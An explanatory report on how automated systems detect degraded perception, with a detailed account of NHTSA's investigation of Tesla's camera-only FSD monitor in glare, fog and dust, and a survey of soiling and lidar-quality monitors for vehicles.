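# When a System Cannot Tell That Its Own Perception Has Degraded

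## What it means for a system to miss its own loss of perception

Automatic systems act on signals about the world, and a signal can become inaccurate while every part of the system works as its makers intended. A household thermostat, for example, measures the air temperature and turns the heating on when the reading drops below a set value. If the sun shines on the sensor, it might read 24 °C while the room is at 16 °C, and the heating stays off. The thermostat gives no warning because 24 °C is an ordinary reading. If someone cut the sensor's wire instead, the thermostat would get no reading and would show an error code.

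A cut wire and a sensor in sunlight are both cases of degradation, a loss of quality or accuracy in the information a system receives about the world. The cut wire is a loud fault because the loss of signal is obvious. The sunlit sensor is a silent fault because its readings are well formed and plausible but wrong, and no error signal comes with them. Silent faults also occur where the stakes are higher. US regulators have investigated Tesla's driver-assistance system over crashes in glare, fog and dust, and a language model that looks up a figure in a database can receive an outdated one in the correct format.

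### Three abilities

Whether the room gets warm again depends on three abilities of the thermostat. The first is to perceive correctly, which here means reading 16 °C. The second is to detect that its perception has failed, which requires a degradation monitor, a part of the system or a separate device that checks whether the input is still good enough to act on. The third is to respond to a detected failure, for instance by running the heating on a timer until the readings make sense again.

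A system can have one of these abilities and lack the next. For example, a car's monitor can report that fog has blinded the camera while the car drives on at the same speed. Experimenters therefore score the abilities separately. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) studied agents, language models that pursue a task by calling tools such as databases and web services. It recorded whether an agent treated a bad result as a problem, whether it changed its plan and whether it still completed the task, on the grounds that missing a problem and failing to get round it call for different repairs. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) took a similar approach to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. It measured their accuracy, confidence and willingness to decline an answer as simulated fog thickened.

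*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of robotics, uses a hypothetical example to show how much a robot can gain by noticing its failures and acting on them. The robot succeeds at each step of a long task with probability 0.98, a monitor catches 90% of the failed steps, and recovery works in 80% of those. The robot therefore rescues 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of its failures, which raises its success rate per step to 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.72 = 0.9944. Over 50 steps, it has about a 76% chance of finishing the task, compared with 36% without a monitor. Halving the failure rate of each step without adding a monitor would raise that chance to only 61%.

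The inputs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that whatever spoils a step doesn't impair the monitor. That assumption often fails for perception. If fog ruins the camera's picture and the monitor uses that same picture, the 90% may drop just when the robot needs the monitor.

### Why noticing is hard in principle

A camera records an image *x* of an empty road. On another day a pedestrian is standing in the road, but low sun washes the figure out and the camera produces the same image. Any monitor *m* that computes its output from *x* alone, however sophisticated, must give the same output on both days. If that output is "alarm", the monitor raises a false alarm on the empty road, where the input is good. If it is "no alarm", the monitor fails to detect the degraded input on the occupied road.

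Computer scientists who study fault diagnosis have formalized this problem. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system that emits the symbol *p* at every time step and may suffer a hidden error. If the system keeps emitting *p* forever after the error, a faulty run looks identical to a healthy one, and no monitor can detect the error. If the output changes to *r* soon afterwards, a monitor that receives an *r* can infer that an error occurred. Bollig also describes a case in which the *r* is certain to come but may take arbitrarily long. Detection is then guaranteed, but it is of little use to a car because it has no deadline.

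Real sensors are noisy, so two states of the world seldom give exactly the same input. They give overlapping ranges of inputs, and Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved how much the overlap costs. Their setting is a gate that admits or refuses a proposed action, such as driving on. The action is safe in one state (the empty road) and unsafe in another (the occupied road). Three numbers describe the situation:

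- α is an upper limit on the probability that the gate admits something unsafe when the road is occupied.
- β is an upper limit on the probability that the gate refuses to drive on when the road is empty.
- δ measures how well the observations separate the two states. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any one event in the sensor data: 0 if the data look the same in both, 1 if they never overlap.

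The theorem that α + β + δ ≥ 1 has a short proof. The gate lets the car proceed on the empty road with probability at least 1 − β. The gate's decision depends only on the observations, so this probability can be at most δ lower on the occupied road. The gate therefore lets the car proceed on the occupied road with probability at least 1 − β − δ, and doing so is always an error, so α must be at least 1 − β − δ. For example, if the sensor has δ = 0.3 and the gate lets the car proceed on 90% of empty roads, it will also let the car proceed on at least 60% of occupied ones.

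Wan and colleagues show that, for simple sensors with a linear response and random noise, the bound on δ grows at most with the square root of the number of observations, so observing for longer has limited benefit. If the two states produce the same average reading no matter how they are probed, the bound stays at zero regardless of the number of observations.

A system with imperfect sensors can still be safe, as Wan and colleagues say explicitly. Their theorem excludes a monitor that determines which state the system is in from the ambiguous signal alone. Designers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, as a fence does by keeping people off a railway track. The system can restrict itself to actions that are safe in both states, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, or it can give up the task and switch to a separate safe mode. Designers may also accept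 a known amount of risk, which the paper's strict worst-case treatment leaves out.

### Outside information and assumptions

The usual remedy is a second source of information. Sun glare does not affect radar, so a camera and a radar together may give different inputs for the empty and the occupied road even when the camera alone does not. This works as long as the two sensors fail for different reasons. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that monitors, planners and recovery mechanisms may share sensors or clocks, so one cause can disable several supposedly independent parts at once (a common-cause failure). Adding more modules that assess the same evidence does not solve this problem. In the robotic search system of *Structured World-State Reasoning for Agentic Robotic Search* (2026), several reasoning modules read one shared map, so an error in the map reaches all of them and comparing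 their conclusions cannot expose it.

Even when a system can compare several sources, it may need an assumption to identify which one has failed. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a car with three modules: an obstacle detector that uses a camera, another that uses lidar (a laser scanner), and a module that merges their results. Two consistency tests compare the outputs. If both tests fail, there are five possible explanations: one particular module is broken, any of the three possible pairs is broken, or all three modules are. The test results fit a single explanation only if we assume that no more than one module breaks at a time. That assumption is reasonable for loose cables but much less so for fog, which can impair a camera and a lidar together.

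Monitors that read a neural network's internal features instead of the raw input can also find two inputs nearly indistinguishable even when they differ clearly at the camera. This is because a network trained to sort images learns whatever helps with the sorting and may discard the rest. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard monitor could flag dogs as unfamiliar. The monitor measured how far each image lay from the training images in the network's feature space. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Cats and dogs differ plainly in the raw pixels, but the network had not learned the difference because its training task had not required it.

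Theoretical work also shows that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires assumptions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that error-free detection is impossible in general when unfamiliar inputs overlap with familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) derives necessary conditions for any method to learn the task.

A monitor can also miss a problem because it checks for a different kind. A separate survey, also titled *Physical AI* (2026), points out that sensor health checks can catch stale data or drifting calibration, but a robot whose sensors are all working may pick up the wrong cup without triggering any of them.

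### Confidence, calibration and abstention

Many systems have no dedicated monitor, so engineers use the model's confidence instead. Internal confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer, read from its outputs. Stated confidence is what the model reports in words or as a number when asked. Either can serve as a warning only if it falls when the input gets worse.

The standard test of a model's confidence is calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often its answers are correct. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stresses that calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, not of any single one. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence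 and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

A model can have zero calibration error and still be useless as a monitor. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence. Suppose 90% of images are clear and the model gets them all right, while the other 10% are so foggy that it guesses among four options and is right 25% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 92.5%. If it reports 92.5% confidence for every image, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the foggy images from the clear ones. The calibration error also depends on the mix of images. If every image were foggy, the same model would be right 25% of the time and still report 92.5% confidence.

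A classifier's probabilities express only how confident it is about which of its known labels fits, as Li and colleagues argue. A model that can only choose between cats and dogs may give an aeroplane one of those labels with high confidence. A monitor has to determine whether the image was fit to classify at all, and the probabilities do not measure that.

Abstention means declining to answer or act because the input is insufficient. Monitors can also abstain. In Bollig's scheme, a monitor has three verdicts: the property holds, it does not hold, and "?", which means the observations so far fit both. The third verdict does not specify what the machine should do next. A model that answers questions about photographs can decline with little loss, but a car at motorway speed cannot, because it keeps moving even when the system does nothing.

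### Permitted conditions and fallback

The vocabulary for driving comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the set of road, speed, weather and light conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. A robotaxi's ODD might cover city streets below 60 km/h in daylight without heavy rain.

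Fallback is the response when the system can no longer continue safely. In an earlier edition of the standard, SAE International (2016), either the user or the system responds, by taking over the driving or by bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. The standard treats driving and fallback as separate functions, so a car may be fully able to drive itself within its ODD and still depend on a person for the fallback. In that case, the car has to issue a request and someone has to be ready to respond.

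This definition calls for a fallback after a relevant system failure or an exit from the ODD. Either event has to be detected before anyone can respond to it. In fog, detecting that the car has left its permitted conditions may require the same sensors that the fog is degrading. The value of a safety certificate limited to clear weather depends on that detection.

### Why designers quieten monitors

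Even where a system can detect degraded perception, detection is harder to do reliably when degradation is rare. Suppose a car drives for 10,000 minutes and its input is degraded in 1% of them. Its monitor detects 90% of the degraded minutes and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others.

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input degraded | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Input good | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
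| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 alarms are real, or 31%. Good minutes outnumber degraded ones 99 to 1, so false alarms from a small share of the good minutes outnumber the real alarms, even though the monitor catches nearly all of the degraded ones. With a degraded share *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the fraction of real alarms is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This fraction depends heavily on *p*. If 10% of minutes were degraded, 83% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

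In the example, the driver gets an alarm about every 35 minutes, and two out of three are false. Drivers learn to ignore such a device, and if the car brakes at each alarm, the needless braking is also a hazard. So designers raise the threshold. If this cuts false alarms to 0.2% of good minutes and lowers the detection rate to 60%, the monitor raises 60 true alarms and about 20 false ones. The device now seems far more trustworthy because 75% of its alarms are real, but misses have risen from 10 to 40. Customers complain about false alarms the same day, while most misses leave no trace because most degraded minutes end without a crash. Designers therefore face more pressure to reduce false alarms than to reduce misses.

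*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports this trade-off for a monitor that follows language-model agents through software tasks and raises an alarm when they get stuck in loops. At a strict threshold, the monitor produced no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of the failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. Much of the looser threshold's apparent success may come from how often these agents fail. The paper gives the monitor a "lift" of 1.02 on this dataset. If the term has its usual meaning, an alarm was only about 2% more likely to be correct than one raised at random.

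Where to set the threshold depends on what acting on an alarm can still achieve. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots in simulation, evaluates each monitor together with the response it triggers. An alarm is useful if it arrives while a remedy is still available and if acting on it is worthwhile, given how common failures are and how much harm each kind of error does. In the driving example, with 198 false alarms to 90 real ones, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of a justified stop is more than 2.2 times the harm of a needless one. A late alarm may have no benefit. *Physical AI*, a robotics overview, gives the example of an alarm that comes after a robot has broken a glass vial, when correcting its grip can no longer help.

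Designers can also leave the alarm alone and delay the response. Uber did this in the test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US transport-accident investigator, the NTSB, examined the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the engineers had added "action suppression" to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It delayed any planned braking for a full second while the car alerted its human operator and handed control back to her. The alarm concerned a hazard on the road, not a degraded sensor, but the motive for delaying the response was the one in the table above. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch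 the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

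## Tesla's driver-assistance system in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is an optional system in Tesla cars that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. Tesla labels it partial automation, which leaves the driver responsible for the car. Its degradation monitor is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see the road well enough and warn the driver. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes in which the warning came too late or not at all.

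### The move to cameras alone

Tesla's cars once combined cameras with a forward-facing radar. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping the radar and relying on cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It developed the monitor at the same time and sent it to existing and new cars in a software update, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's summary closing the first stage of its investigation.

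A camera-only car depends more than a car with radar on a monitor that detects when the camera images are too poor to drive on. Radar waves pass through fog and dust that scatter visible light, so radar may still detect a stopped vehicle when the camera image has washed out. Without radar, the monitor has to assess the camera images using only the images themselves.

NHTSA's investigation covers only conditions that a car cannot overcome by itself, according to the agency's first set of questions to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). Wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and a change in camera exposure with some bright light. That leaves severe glare and anything in the air that hides the road.

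### The Arizona crash

The only fatal crash in the investigation happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. According to a state police account carried by KQED, two vehicles had collided and were blocking one lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped so that two of its occupants could help direct traffic. Just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y hit the 4Runner and one of the helpers, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. Carscoops reported that video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road before the crash. NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, perhaps because the report used UTC, in which 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight.

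A standing order from NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes that involve driver-assistance systems. Tesla reported this crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. NHTSA found that Tesla began developing an update to the monitor the next day, when the original version had been in use for about three years. The dates alone don't prove that the crash prompted the update, but NHTSA also refers to "updates made in response to known subject crashes". It is not public when Tesla's engineers first knew of a weakness in the monitor.

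### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA first investigates a possible defect through a preliminary evaluation. If the concern persists, the agency upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, after which it either closes the case or seeks a recall. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation of FSD, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and published another summary under the same title (2026).

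| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Reported injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Alleged failure | Engineering controls do not react appropriately to reduced visibility | Monitor does not detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The vehicle count covers every car with FSD in the listed model years, whether or not it is known to have had a problem. The count grew partly because the second stage includes models up to 2026. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from reports under the standing order or from the press, and of the other two from Tesla. It also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

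The agency's description of the problem changed more than the numbers did. In 2024 it asked how FSD as a whole coped with poor visibility. By 2026 it assumed that glare and dust degrade the cameras, and asked whether the monitor detects this and warns the driver in time. In principle, Tesla could address the second concern without improving FSD's perception in fog, as long as the car detected the fog early and handed over control while the driver could still act.

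### What NHTSA found

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the monitor did not detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras' view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The agency does not publish how many crashes involved each failure. A monitor that never detects glare needs better detection, while one that detects it a second before impact may need a lower threshold or a faster way to alert the driver.

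Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the monitor again either did not detect the degraded visibility or alerted the driver too late to react. In each crash, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The driving software and the monitor therefore failed together, as expected if both depend on the same impaired images.

Tesla reviewed the nine crashes and concluded that its updated monitor "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it at the time. The update might not have prevented those three, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds. NHTSA therefore extended its concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

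The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. A letter from Senator Markey's office raises a related problem with Tesla's published safety statistics. If a crash destroys the car's data link, Tesla receives no automatic report, so the figures can omit some of the most serious crashes.

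The findings show that the monitor can fail in ordinary glare and dust, and that the first update probably left much of the problem in place. But nine crashes cannot show how often the monitor fails. When it detects fog and the driver takes over, there is no crash to record, so crash records will contain mostly failures, however good the monitor is. Estimating the failure rate would also require records of trips that ended safely.

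### What one must know to judge the monitor

NHTSA asked Tesla for such records on 2 July 2026. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 numbered requests, and much of it would serve as a checklist for any degradation monitor.

In several requests, the agency asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when it alerts the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. It also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before disengagement.

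An invented example shows why each interval matters. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) enters glare 200 metres before a stopped vehicle. The monitor takes two seconds to detect the glare and another second to issue an alert, and the driver takes two more seconds to begin braking. By then the car has covered 150 metres. Braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, it needs another 60 metres to stop, so it hits the vehicle at about 44 km/h. If the monitor were one second faster, the car would stop with 20 metres to spare. Both versions would pass a test that recorded only whether the monitor eventually detected the glare.

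For each crash, NHTSA asks Tesla for the number and type of visibility alerts on that trip and the time between the last alert and the impact. One type is "non-driver facing", which the software records but does not show to the driver. If Tesla's logs contain such alerts from before a crash, the monitor detected the problem and the failure was in what the car did next. The request covers crashes in which FSD was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds before impact, including those in which it handed control to the driver just before the crash.

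Two of the agency's requests concern the monitor's accuracy. The agency names two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which appear to be classifiers trained on example images. For each, it asks how often the component correctly raised an alarm, missed a problem, raised a false alarm, and correctly raised no alarm. All four counts are necessary because a monitor can reach a high hit rate by raising alarms all the time. The agency also asks how many of the training and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust. A monitor trained on thousands of foggy scenes and a handful of dusty ones might score well overall but perform poorly in dust.

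NHTSA also wants the confidence value at which the system triggers each alert, and every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause. Tesla must describe any trade-offs it observed, including changes in the rate of misses. As the earlier calculation showed, raising a threshold to reduce false alarms can multiply the misses. The agency does not allege that Tesla accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, but the period it chose begins almost eight months before the Arizona crash, so Tesla's answer could show whether the monitor had become less sensitive by then.

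Tesla's internal documents also use "regressions" as a measure of performance. In software engineering, a regression is usually something that worked in one version and fails in the next. NHTSA asks how Tesla defines the term and whether the definition has changed over time, since a falling count is weak evidence of improvement if the definition has changed.

NHTSA's most difficult request is for Tesla to describe which reduced-visibility conditions, if any, the system "cannot recognize". The monitor's own records cannot reveal these conditions, because a condition it misses leaves no alert in the log. Tesla would need an independent measure of visibility. It could, for example, drive towards a parked car in fog of known density, record the distance at which the cameras first detect it, and check whether the monitor responds as that detection distance shrinks. NHTSA also requests figures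 that would support this comparison, including the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Even good tests would cover only the conditions that the testers chose. Condensation inside the camera housing may be one condition the system fails to recognize. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the system sometimes misses it, but gives no test data.

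### Tesla's case on glare and radar

Tesla says it has solved the problem of glare. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that, in NHTSA's account, eliminates the camera degradation caused by glare. Tesla has not published a full technical description, but the name suggests that the software works from the light sensor's raw readings. A camera ordinarily converts those readings into a picture suited to human eyes, which can turn a range of very bright values into uniform white. A pedestrian slightly darker than the glare may vanish from the picture but still be present in the raw data.

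If photon counting works that way, it would address one cause of silent failure by giving the software different inputs for an empty road and an occupied one. Once light saturates the sensor, however, the raw readings no longer distinguish the two, and no processing can recover light that dense fog or dust has kept from reaching the lens. The new input can also make an existing monitor less reliable, because a threshold tuned on the old images may be wrong for the new data. NHTSA therefore asks whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds when it introduced photon counting. It also asks which cars have the feature and whether it would have helped in each crash.

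Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended the removal of radar by saying that cameras had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The argument has some merit. An ordinary car radar gives a coarse picture, in which a metal sign or a bridge can resemble a stopped vehicle. When the radar indicates an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice may make the car brake hard for no reason.

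In private messages to Electrek's editor, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He said that no such radar existed at the time and that cameras alone were safer than cameras with the radar then available. The editor replied that suitable radars already existed, and Musk did not respond to that point. Electrek also says Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk against the switch to cameras alone because rain or sun could blind the cameras.

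Musk's claim is about driving as a whole, and most driving takes place in clear conditions. A coarse radar could make the average trip slightly worse and still be valuable in the small share of trips with fog or low sun. It could also be useful without influencing the steering or brakes. The monitor could compare radar readings with the camera images and treat lasting disagreement as a sign that the images have degraded. This would produce its own false alarms, but it would give the monitor evidence that glare does not affect.

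Tesla may have examined this question itself. The papers it gave NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation included one titled "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public. NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the monitor's design and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system in the conditions of the nine crashes, and has asked for related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments. Electrek infers that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. The title would fit such an analysis, but it would equally fit an engineer's proposal or an account of a single incident.

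### The driver as the last safeguard

Tesla's broader defence is that a human driver supervises FSD. The company has repeatedly said that the system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to an Associated Press report quoted in *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*. On this view, a missed detection need not be dangerous, because the driver can see the fog independently of the car and take over whether or not it raises an alert.

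Relying on the driver to notice poor visibility works better in fog than in glare, because low sun ahead can dazzle the driver and the cameras together, a common-cause failure. Even in fog, the driver can see that visibility is poor but not how well the cameras are working. If the car keeps its speed and shows no warning, a driver who knows it has a monitor may reasonably infer that the cameras are still working. An unreliable monitor can therefore be worse than none, because a driver who expected no warnings would have to judge the conditions alone.

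NHTSA raised a similar concern in 2024, writing that drivers in the first four crashes might not have known that they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. FSD does not limit itself to suitable weather, so the driver has to know what the system can handle and decide whether conditions are suitable. The agency asked Tesla how each alert "manages the conveyed confidence of the system", meaning how capable the car appears to the person supervising it.

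Public statements also affect how capable drivers think the car is. KSL's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts* reported that NHTSA told Tesla in May 2024 that its posts could lead people to see FSD as a robotaxi instead of partial automation. In the 2026 request, NHTSA lists 15 statements and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla writes that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk writes that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla's website says that the driver must actively supervise, in a footnote to the claim that the car "Drives for You".

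Tesla has also made the warning less conspicuous. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asks Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise when they need to intervene. The change could be reasonable if the red alert and chime often came on when nothing was wrong, since drivers would have learned to ignore them. Using a milder signal for mild degradation might help drivers keep taking the urgent one seriously.

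Removing the chime is harder to justify than changing the colour. A supervising driver should be watching the road, and a silent message reaches only a driver who looks at the screen. A chime also reaches one who is watching traffic or whose attention has wandered. The change cannot have contributed to the Arizona crash, which happened the year before, but it may matter for later ones. It could also offset improvements in the monitor, because earlier detection saves little time if the driver takes longer to notice the alert.

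FSD could rely less on the driver's attention by slowing down in poor visibility. The Arizona blog post that quotes the Associated Press argues that a driver, human or automated, who cannot see must slow down to avoid hitting whatever may be ahead. Slowing early would also give the driver more time, but the car would still have to recognise that it cannot see as far.

Without a supervising driver, nobody in the car can compensate when the monitor fails to warn that perception has degraded. In May 2025, while Tesla was preparing a paid robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, NHTSA asked how those cars would react to reduced visibility, according to Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025).

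### Where the case stands

Tesla's answers to the July 2026 request were due on 12 August. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the request's 24 items, and the next day NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include the items on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the crash records, the alert thresholds and the changes made to reduce false alarms. The August deadline still applied to the items on response times, the conditions the system cannot recognise, the counts of hits and misses, and the reasons for the yellow alert.

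The 6 August memo appears to be the latest public document. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a recall, closure of the case or a published answer from Tesla. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean finishing this one by September 2027.

Much of what Tesla submits to NHTSA may stay secret. When it sent its first answers in December 2024, Tesla asked for the marked parts to be kept confidential permanently in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024). The company argued that the material would help competitors improve their technology and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. In 2025 it requested confidentiality for an entire follow-up response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). If Tesla treats the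 2026 answers the same way, outsiders will have to rely on NHTSA's summaries to learn how often the monitor fails.

The courts are unlikely to provide the missing information about the Arizona crash because Tesla has settled the lawsuit over it, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported in July. Tesla has said it changed the cameras on older vehicles and is still working with regulators, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

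If NHTSA seeks a recall, the remedy will depend on why the monitor missed the bad conditions. Tesla can correct a badly chosen threshold or a quiet alert with a software update. If the camera data don't contain enough information to distinguish a clear road from a blocked one, better software could at most make the car more cautious whenever its view is in doubt. The car would need another sensor to get the missing information, and Jalopnik points out that the cars Tesla has built since it abandoned radar have no such sensor to switch back on.

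## Monitors that look for blocked, dirty or weather-blinded sensors in cars

A car's cameras, lidars and radars sit behind lenses and covers that collect mud, water and scratches, and the air they sense through may contain fog, rain or dust. Tesla's monitor uses only camera images to detect these problems. Other checks use different evidence and therefore miss different faults.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort sensor faults by cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. They also released software that adds 94 simulated faults to driving recordings: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Public data on bad conditions mostly covers weather, they note, so developers have few examples of a failing image processor or a misaligned radar for training or testing a monitor.

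### Classifiers trained on dirty lenses

The most direct method is to collect images from dirty cameras, mark the dirt by hand and train a neural network to mark it in new images. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019), from the car-parts supplier Valeo, did this for opaque and transparent soiling. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) divided the image into tiles and estimated how much of each tile each type of soiling covered, since one tile often holds several types.

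The purpose was to trigger an automatic lens washer. That makes the threshold easier to choose than in Tesla's case, because a false alarm only wastes some washer fluid. The robotaxi company Waymo also relies on cleaning. Its *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes an automated system with heating elements that keeps the sensors clear so the car doesn't have to pull over.

Valeo published part of its data as WoodScape, the first public dataset of soiled car cameras. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, re-examined it and found several problems. Only 5,000 of the 76,448 images are public. The cameras took seven or eight frames in a row of each scene, and the published split puts frames from the same series into both the training set and the test set, so a network can score well on scenes it was trained on. They also found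 685 images with plainly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous labels, and about 1,375 with labels that conflict with those of similar scenes. If these groups don't overlap, they make up about half of the public set.

Beránek and colleagues made a new split that kept each series together and trained nine networks to classify every pixel, the best of which reached 94.0% accuracy. The tile network had scored 87.4%, but on the full dataset, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a network detects thin dirt, because transparent soiling, such as light dust, covers only 12% of the pixels. A network could get all of it wrong and still score 88%. Because the test images kept their original labels, the 94.0% partly measures agreement with mistaken labels.

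A soiling classifier can detect only what resembles its training images, so one trained on dirty lenses may miss a lens that has drifted out of focus or a clean lens in fog. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) widens the range of examples with simulated scratches, water blur and dirt. However, its simulated dirt consists of patches placed at random within a 10 × 10 grid, and a network may learn to recognize those patches instead of real mud.

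### A sensor's own signal statistics

A lidar sends out laser pulses and records their reflections as a cloud of points. In clear air, the number, brightness and spacing of the points stay within a normal range, so software can look for abnormal values without recognising any object. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) computes a quality score from the brightness of the points and how closely neighbouring points resemble each other. When two lidars were driven through the same heavy rain, the 905-nanometre one picked up scattered false points from droplets and spray, while the 1,550-nanometre one lost points and brightness because water absorbs light at that wavelength. A threshold tuned on one lidar model may therefore be wrong for another.

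The same approach works for radar. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) counted the radar detections of an approaching car in four weather conditions. The radar detected the car in all of them but gave the fewest detections in heavy rain, possibly because of water on the radar's cover.

A low count is ambiguous, since an open field also reflects few laser pulses. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines twelve measurements for a ground robot in a tunnel. Six describe the number and density of lidar points. The others include the age of the latest scan, the brightness of the points, the robot's rotation, and the distance between the positions estimated from lidar and from radar. A neural network learned to compress and reconstruct sequences of 100 scans recorded in clear air. It reconstructs unfamiliar sequences badly,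 so the robot switches from lidar to radar when the reconstruction error exceeds the level that 99% of the clear-air sequences stay below.

The robot drove two routes, each once in clear air and once in dense artificial smoke. In clear air, the monitor triggered no needless switches to radar. In smoke, the lidar data degraded progressively on one route and stopped altogether on the other, and the robot switched to radar both times. The monitor succeeded even though its network had received no data from smoke during training, but four runs are too few to establish a detection rate. The experiment also had no independent record of the robot's position in the tunnel, so it could not measure how accurately the robot located itself after the switch.

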